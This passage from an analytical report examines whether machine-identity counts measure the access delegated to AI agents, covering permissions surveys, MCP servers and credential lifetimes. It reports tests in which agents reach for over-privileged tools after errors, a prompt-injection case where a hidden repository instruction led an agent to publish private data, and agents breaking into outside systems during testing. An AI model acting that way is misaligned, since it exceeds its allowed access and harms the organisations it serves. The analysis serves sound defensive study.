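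Microsoft's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. It reports that workload identities, its term for the identities of programs, outnumber people by ten to one, and that over 40 per cent of super admins are workload identities. Out of 110 identities, 10 would belong to people and at least half, or 55, would be super admins. Even if all ten people were super admins, the other 45 would be programs, making up about 82 per cent of super admins, far more than "over 40 per cent" suggests. Microsoft may have averaged percentages from customers of very different sizes, but the report gives no explanation.

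The number of identities can track the trend in access even if some identities can do more than others, as long as the mix of administrators and ordinary identities stays the same. Microsoft's two similar figures slightly support the idea that the mix is stable, though they cover only a short time and mostly ordinary software. Agents' identities are new and may not resemble the existing mix. Average access per identity falls at a careful firm that gives each new agent a narrow identity, but it could rise at a firm that hurries and gives its first three agents administrator keys.

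If Microsoft is right that half of all identities can already do everything, a firm with such identities can add a thousand more without increasing what its identities can do together. The new identities would give a thief more credentials to steal, and if they belonged to agents, they would bring more of the firm's systems within agents' control. But the count would rise by the same amount if they all belonged to scripts.

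### What counts as excess

The most quoted statistics on permissions are about excessive permissions. According to Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity*, 90 per cent of tokens have them. Articles on the subject often credit Entro with a figure of 97 per cent of all non-human identities, but that figure doesn't appear in the text of the report. The report doesn't explain how Entro determined which permissions were necessary. Entro also objects to several applications sharing a secret, because this violates least privilege, the principle that an identity should have only the permissions its job requires, so it may have counted sharing as excess.

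An analyst can judge whether an identity has too many permissions by comparing those it has with those it uses or those its job requires. The first comparison needs only the logs, while the second needs someone who understands the job. One of the two best-known figures outside Entro's reports is based on the first comparison, and the other on the second.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a finding that identities use only 1 per cent of the permissions granted to them. Their source is a blog post by Microsoft (2023), which summarises the company's 2023 report. More than 60 per cent of the identities were inactive, meaning they had used no permissions in 90 days. If the 1 per cent is an average over all identities, the active ones used about 2.5 per cent.

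The 1 per cent figure largely reflects the fact that half of the identities are super admins. The major clouds had more than 40,000 different permissions between them, and a super admin has them all. A super admin program that needs only 20 would use 0.05 per cent of its permissions. Whenever a cloud provider launches a new service, it also creates new permissions, so that percentage falls further even though the program still uses the same 20.

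A year later the figure had apparently doubled. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) states that the company's software discovered 209 million identities in its customers' clouds, and that only 2 per cent of the 51,000 permissions granted to them were used. The 51,000 seems to be the number of different permissions, not the number of grants. It was a 22 per cent increase on 2022, which implies about 41,800 in that year, close to the "40,000+" permissions that existed according to the earlier report. Taken literally, the 2 per cent therefore means that about 1,000 kinds of permission were used by at least one identity and the other 50,000 by none, which is a different measure from the share an average identity uses.

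Other figures use different measures. In Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), more than 90 per cent of identities used less than 5 per cent of their permissions. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* cites the security company Permiso's figure of 5.3 per cent of permissions used across all users and roles in 2022. These figures all support the claim that most cloud permissions go unused, but they don't form a trend.

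*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) covers 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a list of steps that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to test a program whenever somebody changes its code. Of these workflows, 99.8 per cent were over-privileged, because they could change the repository as well as read it. A share so close to 100 per cent probably reflects a default setting more than hundreds of thousands of separate decisions.

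The workflows are a rare case of identities with alike permissions, as the fourth premise requires. Their number would still be a doubtful measure of access, because permission to change a student's abandoned exercise counts the same as permission to change a component that thousands of companies build into their products.

Neither study is about AI agents. The workflows are fixed lists of steps, and Microsoft's workload identities are virtual machines, apps, services, containers and scripts. Both studies appeared before companies had many agents. They suggest the access an agent is likely to inherit when somebody connects it to an existing account, but they can't show how much access agents have.

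The share of its permissions that an agent uses is also a poor measure of whether it has too many. Unused permissions can be necessary. A backup job, for example, may need its permission to restore a database only once in ten years. Agents can also use permissions that their work doesn't require. If an agent uses an administrator's tool for a job that a clerk's tool could have done, it uses a larger share of its permissions and so looks less over-privileged by this measure. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa make the related point that an agent's repeated use of a permission is evidence that its work needs the permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it permanently.

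### Agents and organisational data

In the 2026 survey by Palo Alto Networks, which covered agents' permissions directly, respondents estimated on average that 40 per cent of their AI agents and 40 per cent of their machine identities had access to organisational data, compared with 42 per cent of their employees.

This is the best support for treating identities as alike, since an agent's identity would be exactly as likely to have access to data as any other machine's. But this only distinguishes identities with access from those without, so an agent that can look up one supplier's address counts the same as one that can delete the whole ledger.

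It is also unclear what the other 60 per cent of agents could do without access to the organisation's data, since even an agent that summarises meetings has to process what people said in them. Respondents probably had sensitive data in mind, because the report's examples are financial records, personal and health information, intellectual property and high-value business systems. They would then have differed on which data counted as sensitive.

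Palo Alto Networks publishes the distribution of answers for employees. Seven per cent of organisations put the share of staff with access below 11 per cent, while 19 per cent put it above 61 per cent. The midpoints of the ten bands average 42 per cent, so the headline figure seems to be an average that counts every organisation equally. If the company calculated the figure for agents in the same way, a firm with three agents counted as much as a firm with 30,000. The average would then not be the share of all agents that have access, and multiplying it by the number of agents could give a badly wrong total.

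The respondents may not have known what their machine identities were permitted to do. Eighty-four per cent believed their organisation could at least moderately improve its awareness of the permissions granted to service accounts and connectors, and Palo Alto Networks concludes that few organisations can say precisely what their agents can access. Only 15 per cent defined a "privileged identity" as including any machine identity with access to sensitive data. The most common definition (39 per cent) covered only IT administrators or their equivalents, so a firm's official count of privileged identities might not include any of its agents.

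### What MCP servers are able to do

Researchers can examine the tools that agents use instead of asking managers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the source code of 2,562 MCP servers listed in an online directory. They searched it automatically for calls to sensitive functions, such as those that open files or start other programs.

| Type of function | Servers whose code calls it | Share |
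|---|---|---|
| network, such as contacting a website | 1,438 | 56% |
| system, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| files | 613 | 24% |
| memory | 25 | 1% |

The servers differ in what they can do for an agent, so counting them would not show how much access they provide. But the shares in the table don't measure how many servers are dangerous, because even a tool that fetches the weather forecast has to use the network, and a call in the code doesn't show that anybody ever ran it.

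The table doesn't show permissions granted either. MCP servers usually run on the user's computer with little or no isolation, unlike phone apps, which need permission to open the photo album. The weather tool therefore has permission to read the user's files even if its code never does so. An agent that calls the tool gets only a forecast, but someone who tampers with its code can read the files. A server with a tool that runs any command the agent chooses lets the agent do more or less everything the user can do on that computer.

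Li and colleagues also conclude that developer tools are among the most intensive users of sensitive functions, with 626 calls. Their own table makes this doubtful, because the calls it lists for developer tools by type add up to 824. The sum can exceed the total if the numbers are counts of servers, since one server can appear under several types, but not if they are counts of calls. Developer tools may come first simply because there are so many of them. The 1,837 "calls" attributed to servers with ten or fewer GitHub stars, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that less popular servers are riskier, may also just reflect the number of such servers.

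### Choosing the more powerful tool

Two agents with identical permissions may use them very differently. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 simulated tasks in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. In one task, an employee has a new manager and the agent has to update the personnel records using any of six tools. Three make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three have far more power, such as writing directly to the database or using master credentials to update every directory in the company. All six can complete the task, so the agent doesn't need the powerful ones.

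The first time the agent tries each ordinary tool, it gets a temporary error that has nothing to do with permissions. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model turned to a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks: 5 times as its first choice, 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and 35 after two had.

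In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had also tested, and added a second measure, the share of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | Too early, original test | Too early, repeat | At any point, repeat |
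|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Of these seven models, four exceeded 30 per cent in the original test but only two did in the repeat. The eighth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 63.4 per cent. Llama's result changed most. After an error it often called a tool that didn't exist, so its low score partly reflects failure to do the task. The tests also differed in the order of the tools and the way the models ran, so "six of eleven" is better evidence that the behaviour is common than of its exact frequency.

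Kimi's rate of over-privileged choices also depends on the definition of excess. Kimi usually tried each ordinary tool once and then took a powerful one. The original measure allows this and gives a rate of 18 per cent. But the ordinary tools worked on the second attempt, so the powerful tool was still unnecessary. Counting these choices as over-privileged raises the rate to 87 per cent.

In both tests every model had the same six tools for each task, so the differences come from the model and its instructions, not from permissions. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege level and told the model to prefer the lowest, Qwen3.5's rate of early choices fell from 38.4 to 2.9 per cent. A firm could make the same improvement without changing any permissions, so neither its count of identities nor its list of grants would show it.

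The tests are a limited guide to how real agents behave. All the tools were simulated, and the developers have since released newer models. The tests also forced an error on every first attempt, which doesn't happen in real work. When those errors were removed, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1 per cent of tasks. Claude's rates were low, but it completed only a fifth of the tasks and mostly stopped to report the errors.

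### A thousand readers and ten administrators

An obvious fix is to weight each identity by its permissions before adding them up. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. They intend the weights to discourage an agent from asking for more power, but the weights can also be used to compare firms.

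Two firms have 200 databases each. The reader firm has 1,000 machine identities, and each can read one database, so there are five identities for every database. The administrator firm has only ten identities, but each can administer all 200 databases. (For each database, only the highest level of permission counts.)

| Measure | Reader firm | Administrator firm |
|---|---|---|
| number of identities | 1,000 | 10 |
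| one weight per identity | 1,000 | 90 |
| one weight per identity and database | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| each database counted once | 200 | 1,800 |

The reader firm has a hundred times as many identities as the administrator firm. Giving each identity a single weight, with 9 for an administrator, narrows the gap but leaves the reader firm first. An administrator would need a weight of more than 100 to reverse the order, and no fact about the firms determines whether 9 or 100 is right. With a weight of 9, the order changes only when the sum also includes the number of databases each identity covers.

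Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that the weights leave out how sensitive the data is. If the reader firm is a hospital and the administrator firm makes garden furniture, an inspector might reasonably visit the hospital first.

The sum has a more serious flaw, which is that it counts the same access repeatedly. The ten administrators can all do exactly the same things. An eleventh would add 1,800 to the sum but would open no new database. What the identities can do together is the *union* of their permissions, in which every permission counts once however many identities have it. For two identities with permissions *X* and *Y*,

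size of union = size of *X* + size of *Y* − size of the overlap.

The last row of the table applies this to the two firms. The administrator firm still comes first, but by nine to one instead of eighteen to one.

The sum can also be far too low. Suppose someone at the reader firm saves an administrator's password in one of the databases, and the password gives full control of all 200. The firm's identities still add up to 1,000, but their reach is now 1,800, the same as at the administrator firm, because the five identities that can read this database can all use the password. An AI agent using one of the five can take over every database, even though it was granted only a single read-only permission.

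To compute reach, an analyst therefore has to proceed in rounds:

1. List everything that the identity has permission to do.
2. Find every credential it can read or create with those permissions.
3. Add whatever these credentials unlock.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

The result is again a union, because two stored passwords may open the same system. For several agents, the analyst takes the union of their individual results. The second step is hard in practice, because somebody has to know where all the passwords are. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give credentials inside tools and tokens kept by tool servers as two reasons an agent's real authority exceeds what anyone has recorded. They treat how to account for that authority soundly as an open research question.

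A complete list of what an agent can access would not be enough to determine how dangerous it is, because permissions can be more dangerous in combination than separately. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub. An instruction hidden in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent had permission for each step, and the harm came from the combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out.

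Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore multiply the score for an agent's permissions by 1 / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of these three elements that the agent has had in the current session. The multiplier is 1.5 with one element and 3 with two. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the system refuses the request. Two permissions to read would score 3 units in a session that has included only untrusted text, and 6 units if it has also included private data. Nobody has yet tested whether these scores track actual harm, and the researchers present them as a way to rank an agent's options, not as estimates of loss.

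### Credentials that lead to other credentials

Stored passwords like the one at the reader firm are common. Microsoft found exposed secrets in 23 per cent of the code repositories it analysed for its 2024 report. If those repositories are typical, an agent that can read 50 repositories would probably find secrets in about eleven or twelve, though some of the secrets will no longer work.

The same report counts attack paths, which are routes by which an intruder could break in and move between systems to reach something valuable. The average organisation had 351, but 42 per cent had none and 7 per cent had more than 1,000. Insecure credentials played a part in 66 per cent of the paths. Most paths begin with a system that is open to the internet, so their number doesn't measure what an agent inside the organisation could reach. But it does show that reach differs greatly between organisations,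 and that a few badly placed credentials can matter more than thousands of others.

The theft of tokens from Salesloft in August 2025 is an extreme case. Salesloft sells Drift, a chat tool that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers. Thieves obtained the OAuth tokens for these connections and used them to export data from one company after another. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected. The thieves then searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys to other systems, much as in the second step of the procedure above.

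In a customer's inventory, the connection to Drift would have been perhaps one entry, or 0.02 per cent of the count for a firm with 5,000 machine identities. Whoever held all the tokens could do whatever each of hundreds of companies had allowed Drift to do, and no single company's inventory could have shown that combined access. The thieves were people, but an AI agent with the same tokens would have had the same access.

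Agents have also exceeded their permissions on their own. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing.

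## How long credentials last

Every entry in an agent's delegated access has a period, so the fourth premise requires machine identities to have similar lifetimes as well as similar permissions. But a credential's lifetime is a poor guide to how long the access lasts. Suppose the invoice agent swaps its permanent API key for a token that expires after an hour and is renewed automatically by its software. The agent can still draft payments at any time, with no end date, but the firm now issues 24 credentials a day for an agent that used to need only one in total.

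### Valid now or issued this year

A count can cover the credentials that are valid at one moment or all those issued over a day, a month or a year. If the rate of issue is steady, the two are related by

number valid = rate of issue × average lifetime.

The same relation holds for a hotel, which has 150 guests at a time if 50 arrive every day and stay three nights on average.

Suppose a firm has 500 programs, and each uses a one-hour token and gets a new one when it expires. The firm issues 12,000 tokens a day, but only 500 are valid at once. The programs can do the same things they could do with 500 permanent keys, so an analyst who counts a day's tokens would overstate the access in use by a factor of 24. If the firm cut the token lifetime to 15 minutes, the daily count would rise to 48,000 with no change in access.

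(In practice programs renew a little early to avoid a gap. If each gets its new token after 55 minutes, about 545 are valid at any moment.)

Short lifetimes make a stolen credential less useful. A stolen token stops working within an hour, but a stolen permanent key works until somebody revokes it. Short-lived credentials also have to be replaced more often, so a count of credentials issued can rise sharply because a firm has improved its security.

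Counting credentials over a period rather than at one moment also changes the share that belongs to agents. Suppose a firm has 100 agents with one-hour tokens and 900 ordinary programs with permanent keys. Agents hold 10 per cent of the credentials valid at any moment, but over a day they use 2,400 of 3,300, or 73 per cent. That is almost the share in the Palo Alto Networks survey, although there is no evidence that its respondents counted this way.

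### Keys that outlive their services

Counting only valid credentials does not solve the problem if firms forget to revoke them. Suppose a firm creates 200 services a year, gives each a permanent key, and retires each after two years without deleting its key.

| End of year | Working keys | Services in use | Orphaned keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
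| 4 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

With 200 new services a year, each lasting two years, the number of services settles at 400. The number of keys keeps growing because the keys have no end date. In the fifth year the firm's key count grows by 25 per cent, although the firm runs no more services than before. If it then deleted the orphaned keys, the count would fall by 60 per cent and no service would lose any access.

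Counting orphaned keys also understates the share of keys in use that agents hold. If 200 of the 400 services in the fifth year are agents, they hold half of the keys in use but only a fifth of the keys in the inventory.

The leftover keys still matter for security, since all 1,000 keys work for whoever finds them, including an AI agent that can read the file where one is stored. They belong in a measure of reach but not in one of delegated access, because the service that was given the access no longer exists. Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey also describe logins that "often remain active for years after a project has been completed".

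### Shorter lives for web certificates

The maximum lifetime of public web certificates is already being cut, for reasons unrelated to AI agents. These certificates let a browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real website. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to reduce the maximum from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour.

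The dates appear in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The last column below gives the minimum number of certificates that a firm with 1,000 web servers must obtain each year if each server has its own certificate.

| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Certificates per year |
|---|---|---|
| before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 917 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1,825 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3,650 |
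| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7,766 |

If a firm with 1,000 servers switches from 398-day web certificates to 47-day ones, it has to renew them about 8.5 times as often, but the number of servers and their access stay the same. A web certificate proves a server's name to its visitors and doesn't give the server permission to read or change anything elsewhere.

The CA/Browser Forum gives several reasons for the cut. The information in a certificate goes out of date, for example when a web address changes hands. Browsers can't reliably tell when an issuer has withdrawn a certificate. Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to replace an encryption method that turns out to be weak. The Forum does not cite AI, and the trend toward shorter lifetimes is much older than AI agents. The Forum's first rules, which took effect in 2012, set a limit of 60 months.

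How much this will inflate published counts depends on whether they include expired certificates. An inventory that keeps expired certificates for a year would list 1,917 under the old limit (1,000 valid and 917 expired) and 8,766 under the new one, or about 4.6 times as many. An inventory of only valid certificates would grow less, but would probably still grow, because firms replace certificates before they expire. A firm that used to renew its 1,000 certificates once a year had about 1,090 valid at a time, including old ones that overlapped with their replacements. If it renews 47-day certificates monthly, it will have about 1,545, an increase of 42 per cent for the same servers.

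Palo Alto Networks estimates that the change will increase manual work eight- to twelvefold, from roughly 4,000 hours a year to 48,000 for a firm with 1,000 certificates. Monthly renewal may also explain this estimate, since the higher figure is twelve times the lower. The higher figure applies only to a firm that automates nothing.

The rules cover only publicly trusted certificates for servers on the internet. They exclude certificates that a company issues for its own internal use, which Palo Alto Networks describes as part of a much larger estate. The new schedule will affect only part of a company's count, and an analyst comparing 2026 with 2029 will have to separate that part from the rest.

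### How often organisations replace keys

Most credentials that programs log in with have no such schedule. Organisations have to *rotate* them, which means issuing new ones and withdrawing the old. The program keeps its permissions throughout. If a firm rotates a program's key every 90 days, the program will use about 40 keys over ten years of continuous access.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 professionals, 85 per cent of them in the United States, about credential rotation at their organisations. Its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of organisations fail to rotate most of their machine credentials every 90 days, and that only 8 per cent rotate more than 75 per cent of them that often. These figures add up to 100 per cent, so they can both describe the full sample only if no organisation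 rotates between half and three quarters of its credentials that often.

Other accounts of the survey help to resolve this. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, gives 59 per cent as the share of organisations that rotate fewer than half of their credentials each quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* adds that 15 per cent don't know their rate. If the answers exclude one another, they fit together like this:

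| Share of machine credentials rotated every 90 days | Organisations |
|---|---|
| more than 75% | 8% |
| between half and 75% | 18% (the remainder) |
| fewer than half | 59% |
| don't know | 15% |

The 92 per cent figure seems to include everyone outside the top row, even those who don't know. About a quarter of organisations rotate at least half of their credentials every three months, and 59 per cent say they don't. That is still a bad result, but it is considerably milder than the headline figure.

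Infosecurity Magazine and ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* make the figure look even worse by leaving out the word "majority", so that 92 per cent of organisations appear not to rotate their credentials every 90 days at all. The magazine's headline also misreports the finding that 76 per cent of organisations saw growth in machine identities as a 76 per cent increase in those identities, caused by AI agents.

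The survey provides little information about agents' credentials. Its rotation questions concerned all machine identities, and its figure for agents, 73 per cent of organisations, covers "agentic AI or automations" that need credentials. A firm whose only automation is a nightly backup job could truthfully answer yes. ITPro leaves out "automations" when it reports the figure. It also reports that 5 per cent of security leaders at organisations already using agents don't know whether they have any, which is contradictory.

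Still, the survey is more independent than most in this field. According to Greene, the sponsors had no part in the design, data collection or analysis. The survey supports the claim that many machine credentials last longer than 90 days, but it can't show how much longer, because a key replaced every six months and a key that is never replaced both count as failures.

Firms have a practical reason not to replace old keys. GitGuardian explains that copies of a key may sit in build systems, in several code repositories and with outside suppliers, and any copy that someone overlooks stops working when the firm disables the old key. In the Shai-Hulud 2 data, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

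### Old keys that still work

GitGuardian has measured lifetimes directly by retesting leaked secrets years later. Of the secrets it found on public GitHub in 2022 and confirmed as working, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 per cent in January 2026. Owners therefore revoked only about 9 per cent of the remaining secrets in that year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for the number still working to halve.

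Later leaks follow a similar pattern. GitGuardian reports that 66 per cent of secrets found in 2023 still work, compared with 70 per cent for 2024 and 77 per cent for 2025. If the years are comparable, most owners who respond to a leak do so within the first year, and secrets that still work after that tend to keep working.

These percentages apply only to secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them. In one place GitGuardian describes the 64 per cent as a share of all secrets leaked in 2022, which would be a much stronger claim, because many leaked strings have expired or can't be tested.

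People who leak keys in public are probably more careless than average, so other keys might be withdrawn sooner. But a leak is also a strong reason to withdraw a key, and GitGuardian emails developers when it finds one. If a third or fewer of leaked keys are withdrawn within three years, keys that haven't leaked may well last longer. Either way, the 2022 keys predate today's AI agents, so their long lifetimes reflect how people manage ordinary software.

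Cloud accounts also contain many old keys. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), by the monitoring software company Datadog, uses telemetry from thousands of the company's customers. It covers three kinds of identity: IAM users on Amazon's cloud, AWS (used by both people and programs), service accounts on Google's cloud, and applications registered in Microsoft's Entra ID directory. The table combines its results with those of Datadog (2025) and the 2024 edition of *State of Cloud Security*.

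| Identities with a key older than | One year, 2024 | One year, 2025 | Three years, 2023 | Three years, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM users | 60% | 59% | 20% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 62% | 55% | about 17% | 29% |
| Microsoft Entra ID applications | 46% | 40% | not given here | about 13% |

The share of old keys can rise even if their number doesn't. Datadog counts only identities with at least one active key, and many firms are moving to methods that don't need permanent keys. Suppose a firm has 100 identities with active keys, 20 of them with keys over three years old. If it moves 33 of those with newer keys to short-lived credentials, 67 remain, and the share with old keys rises from 20 to about 30 per cent, matching the AWS trend.

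Datadog found that 54 per cent of organisations that connect GitHub's build pipelines to AWS now use only short-lived credentials, up from 37 per cent in 2024. The share is 22 per cent for Google's cloud and 5 per cent for Microsoft's. A pipeline that runs 100 times a day might previously have used one key for years, but with a new credential for each run it needs 36,500 a year.

Datadog's 2024 data also gives a rough idea of how many keys are orphaned. More than half of the AWS users with a key over a year old had not used their credentials for 90 days. These inactive users made up over 30 per cent of all the users Datadog examined. Some of their keys may belong to jobs that run once a year, so the 30 per cent may include users whose keys are not orphaned. But it suggests that the example of the firm with 600 leftovers among 1,000 keys is exaggerated, though not absurd.

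A key that was more than three years old in September 2026 was created before companies had many agents. An agent may have taken it over since, but you can't tell that from the key's age.

### The credentials that agents use

Akeyless, a company that sells short-lived credentials, surveyed 400 IT and security leaders about AI agents. Its *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of organisations use short-lived credentials for their agents, while every organisation uses some persistent ones. If both figures are right, the other 55 per cent rely on persistent credentials alone.

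Akeyless uses "persistent" broadly. It includes OAuth tokens, many of which expire within hours, and service accounts, which are accounts rather than credentials and can log in with one-hour tokens. This broad definition makes it less surprising that every organisation has at least one example. It is still odd that all 400 are included when only 94 per cent report using agents, unless the rest skipped the question.

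The 45 per cent counts organisations, not agents, so it would include one with a single careful pilot project and 300 agents on permanent keys. Only 44 per cent of organisations say they know where all their agents' credentials are stored, which makes a more exact answer hard to get from a survey. (Agents that the security staff don't know about would be missing in any case.)

GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in the configuration files of MCP servers and could confirm that 2,117 of them, or 8.8 per cent, worked at the time. The rest include secrets that no longer worked and possibly some that GitGuardian had no way to test. Counting all 24,008 as access held by agents could therefore overstate that access by a factor of about eleven, even though this count concerns agents much more directly than the usual ratios do.

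Datadog found that nearly half of organisations using Google's Gemini models do so with long-lived keys, compared with 17 per cent of those using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Like the leaked keys for AI services, these keys only let programs call a model, so the finding is not about the credentials that agents hold.

Firms may simply be applying their existing credential habits to agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) concludes that AI magnifies existing problems with machine identities rather than creating a new kind. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, fewer than half of organisations said they revoke credentials as part of managing agents. Testing the premise would require comparing how long credentials last for agents and for other programs in the same firms, but no source here does that.

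### Permission-time

A measure that includes lifetime can avoid some of these errors. Call it *permission-time*: for each identity, multiply the number of permissions it holds by the time for which it holds them, then add up the results. If identity *i* holds *p* permissions for *t* hours,

permission-time = sum of *p*ᵢ × *t*ᵢ.

The invoice agent's key grants eight permissions. Over a month of 30 days, three ways of giving it those permissions compare as follows:

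| Arrangement | Credentials used in the month | Permission-hours |
|---|---|---|
| permanent key | 1 | 5,760 |
| one-hour tokens, renewed around the clock | 720 | 5,760 |
| one one-hour token for each nightly run | 30 | 240 |

Permission-time is correctly the same for the permanent key and the constantly renewed tokens, although using the tokens takes 720 times as many credentials. Replacing the permanent key with a nightly token reduces permission-time by 96 per cent, because the agent then has access only while it works. The same change increases the credential count thirtyfold.

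Palo Alto Networks reports that organisations, on average, grant 39 per cent of their privileged access only when a task needs it. That figure covers people and machines together, so the share for agents alone may be higher or lower.

Permission-time works best for risks that build up over time. Thieves get another chance to find a forgotten key every day, so a key that works for four years is more dangerous than one with the same access that works for a week. It is also easy to calculate how much permission-time comes from orphaned keys. The firm with 1,000 working keys accumulates 24,000 key-hours a day, of which 14,400 come from its 600 orphaned keys.

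Permission-time is a poor guide to what an agent could do in a short time. Suppose a firm has 30,000 customer records and an agent can read ten a second. The agent can read them all in 50 minutes, before a one-hour token expires. A token valid for a year has 8,760 times the permission-time, but it would only add the records of new customers. Palo Alto Networks reports that the fastest real intrusions already reach data theft in 72 minutes.

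An agent's access can also outlast its token. An agent with permission to create keys could make a permanent one in its first minute, and that key would keep working after the token expired.

A short lifetime does not stop an agent that keeps receiving new tokens. Akeyless reports that organisations estimate they need 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week to contain it. A thief with a copied one-hour token would lose access long before then, but an agent that follows a hidden instruction, or pursues an aim its owners never gave it, can renew its token every hour until somebody notices and stops the renewals.

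The usefulness of permission-time, like that of any sum of permissions, depends on which permissions matter, and the few that a firm overlooks may be the most important. After thieves stole tokens from Okta, staff at the internet company Cloudflare replaced credentials but missed several, according to Akeyless. Replacing and withdrawing the others removed nearly all of the thieves' permission-time, but the thieves used the remaining credentials to get into Cloudflare's internal systems.

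## Comparing identity counts with records of agents' tools and actions

If identity counts are a good proxy for the access delegated to AI agents, they should agree with independent evidence of that access. Researchers have counted the tools that developers publish for agents, and a few companies have released statistics on the requests that agents send. This evidence is partial, but it does not depend on counting machine identities.

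### Tools that developers publish

Stein, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected tools from public MCP servers. Most of the servers came from a GitHub search, and most of the rest from a registry called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that a language model judged not to be real servers. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools.

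The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or clicking in a browser. Human experts sorted samples without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81 per cent of the time.

The study's best-known result is that by February 2026 action tools had risen to 65 per cent of use, measured by downloads. Only 36 per cent of the tools are action tools, but the servers that contain them get more downloads. The download figures come from NPM and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software packages.

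The paper gives the starting value for the rise, in November 2024, as 27 per cent, while the Institute's blog post on Stein's study gives 24 per cent. Neither explains the difference. Other figures also differ slightly (AI tools helped to write 28 per cent of the servers according to the paper, 29 per cent according to the blog post), so the two texts probably use different versions of the analysis. The starting value is also the least reliable part of the series, because MCP had only just appeared. Even in January 2025 there were only about 80,000 downloads, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so reclassifying one popular server could have moved the early share by a few points. The increase is 38 points according to the paper and 41 according to the blog post, a difference of little practical importance.

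The two texts also differ on the number of servers for payments. The blog reports an increase from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026, while the paper reports an increase from 47 to 1,578 by February 2026. The extra month explains nearly all of the difference, because growth from 46 to 1,200 in a year is about 31 per cent a month, and another month at that rate gives about 1,575.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, roughly in line with public tools of all kinds, which grew 36-fold. Some of the payment servers may be unable to make payments, because a chart in the paper counts servers with "any tools for payments", and the lowest payment level in Stein's classification covers only viewing invoices or past payments.

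### Downloads are not use

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and downloads are a poor measure of later use. A developer may install a server, try it once and never use it again. A team that rebuilds its test machines fifty times a day may download the same server each time. Download counts also leave out a clerk who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot, and an agent that uses a server hosted by another company. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

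The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a file management server has three tools that read files and seven that write them. If 100 people install it and use it only to read files, the calculation still counts 1,000 uses, including 700 actions.

Stein's results don't include private tools. A bank that builds its own connection between an agent and its payment system has no reason to publish it, so the tools with the most serious access are probably the least visible. Stein describes the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, which is reasonable for the number of tools. But 65 per cent may not be a lower bound on the share of actions, because private tools might be mostly for reading.

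Even a complete list of installed tools would not show what access people have delegated to agents. A payment tool can't pay anyone until somebody gives it credentials for an account, and the download record is the same whether that account holds €50 or €50 million.

### Requests that agents send

Logs of actual requests exclude tools that nobody uses, and they give very different results. Composio connects agents to other companies' apps. Its *Agents @ Work* (2026) reports that over seven days, 93 per cent of the requests in its sample read data and about 7 per cent created, updated or deleted it. Atlassian, which sells software for tracking tasks and sharing documents, reports that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP server are writes.

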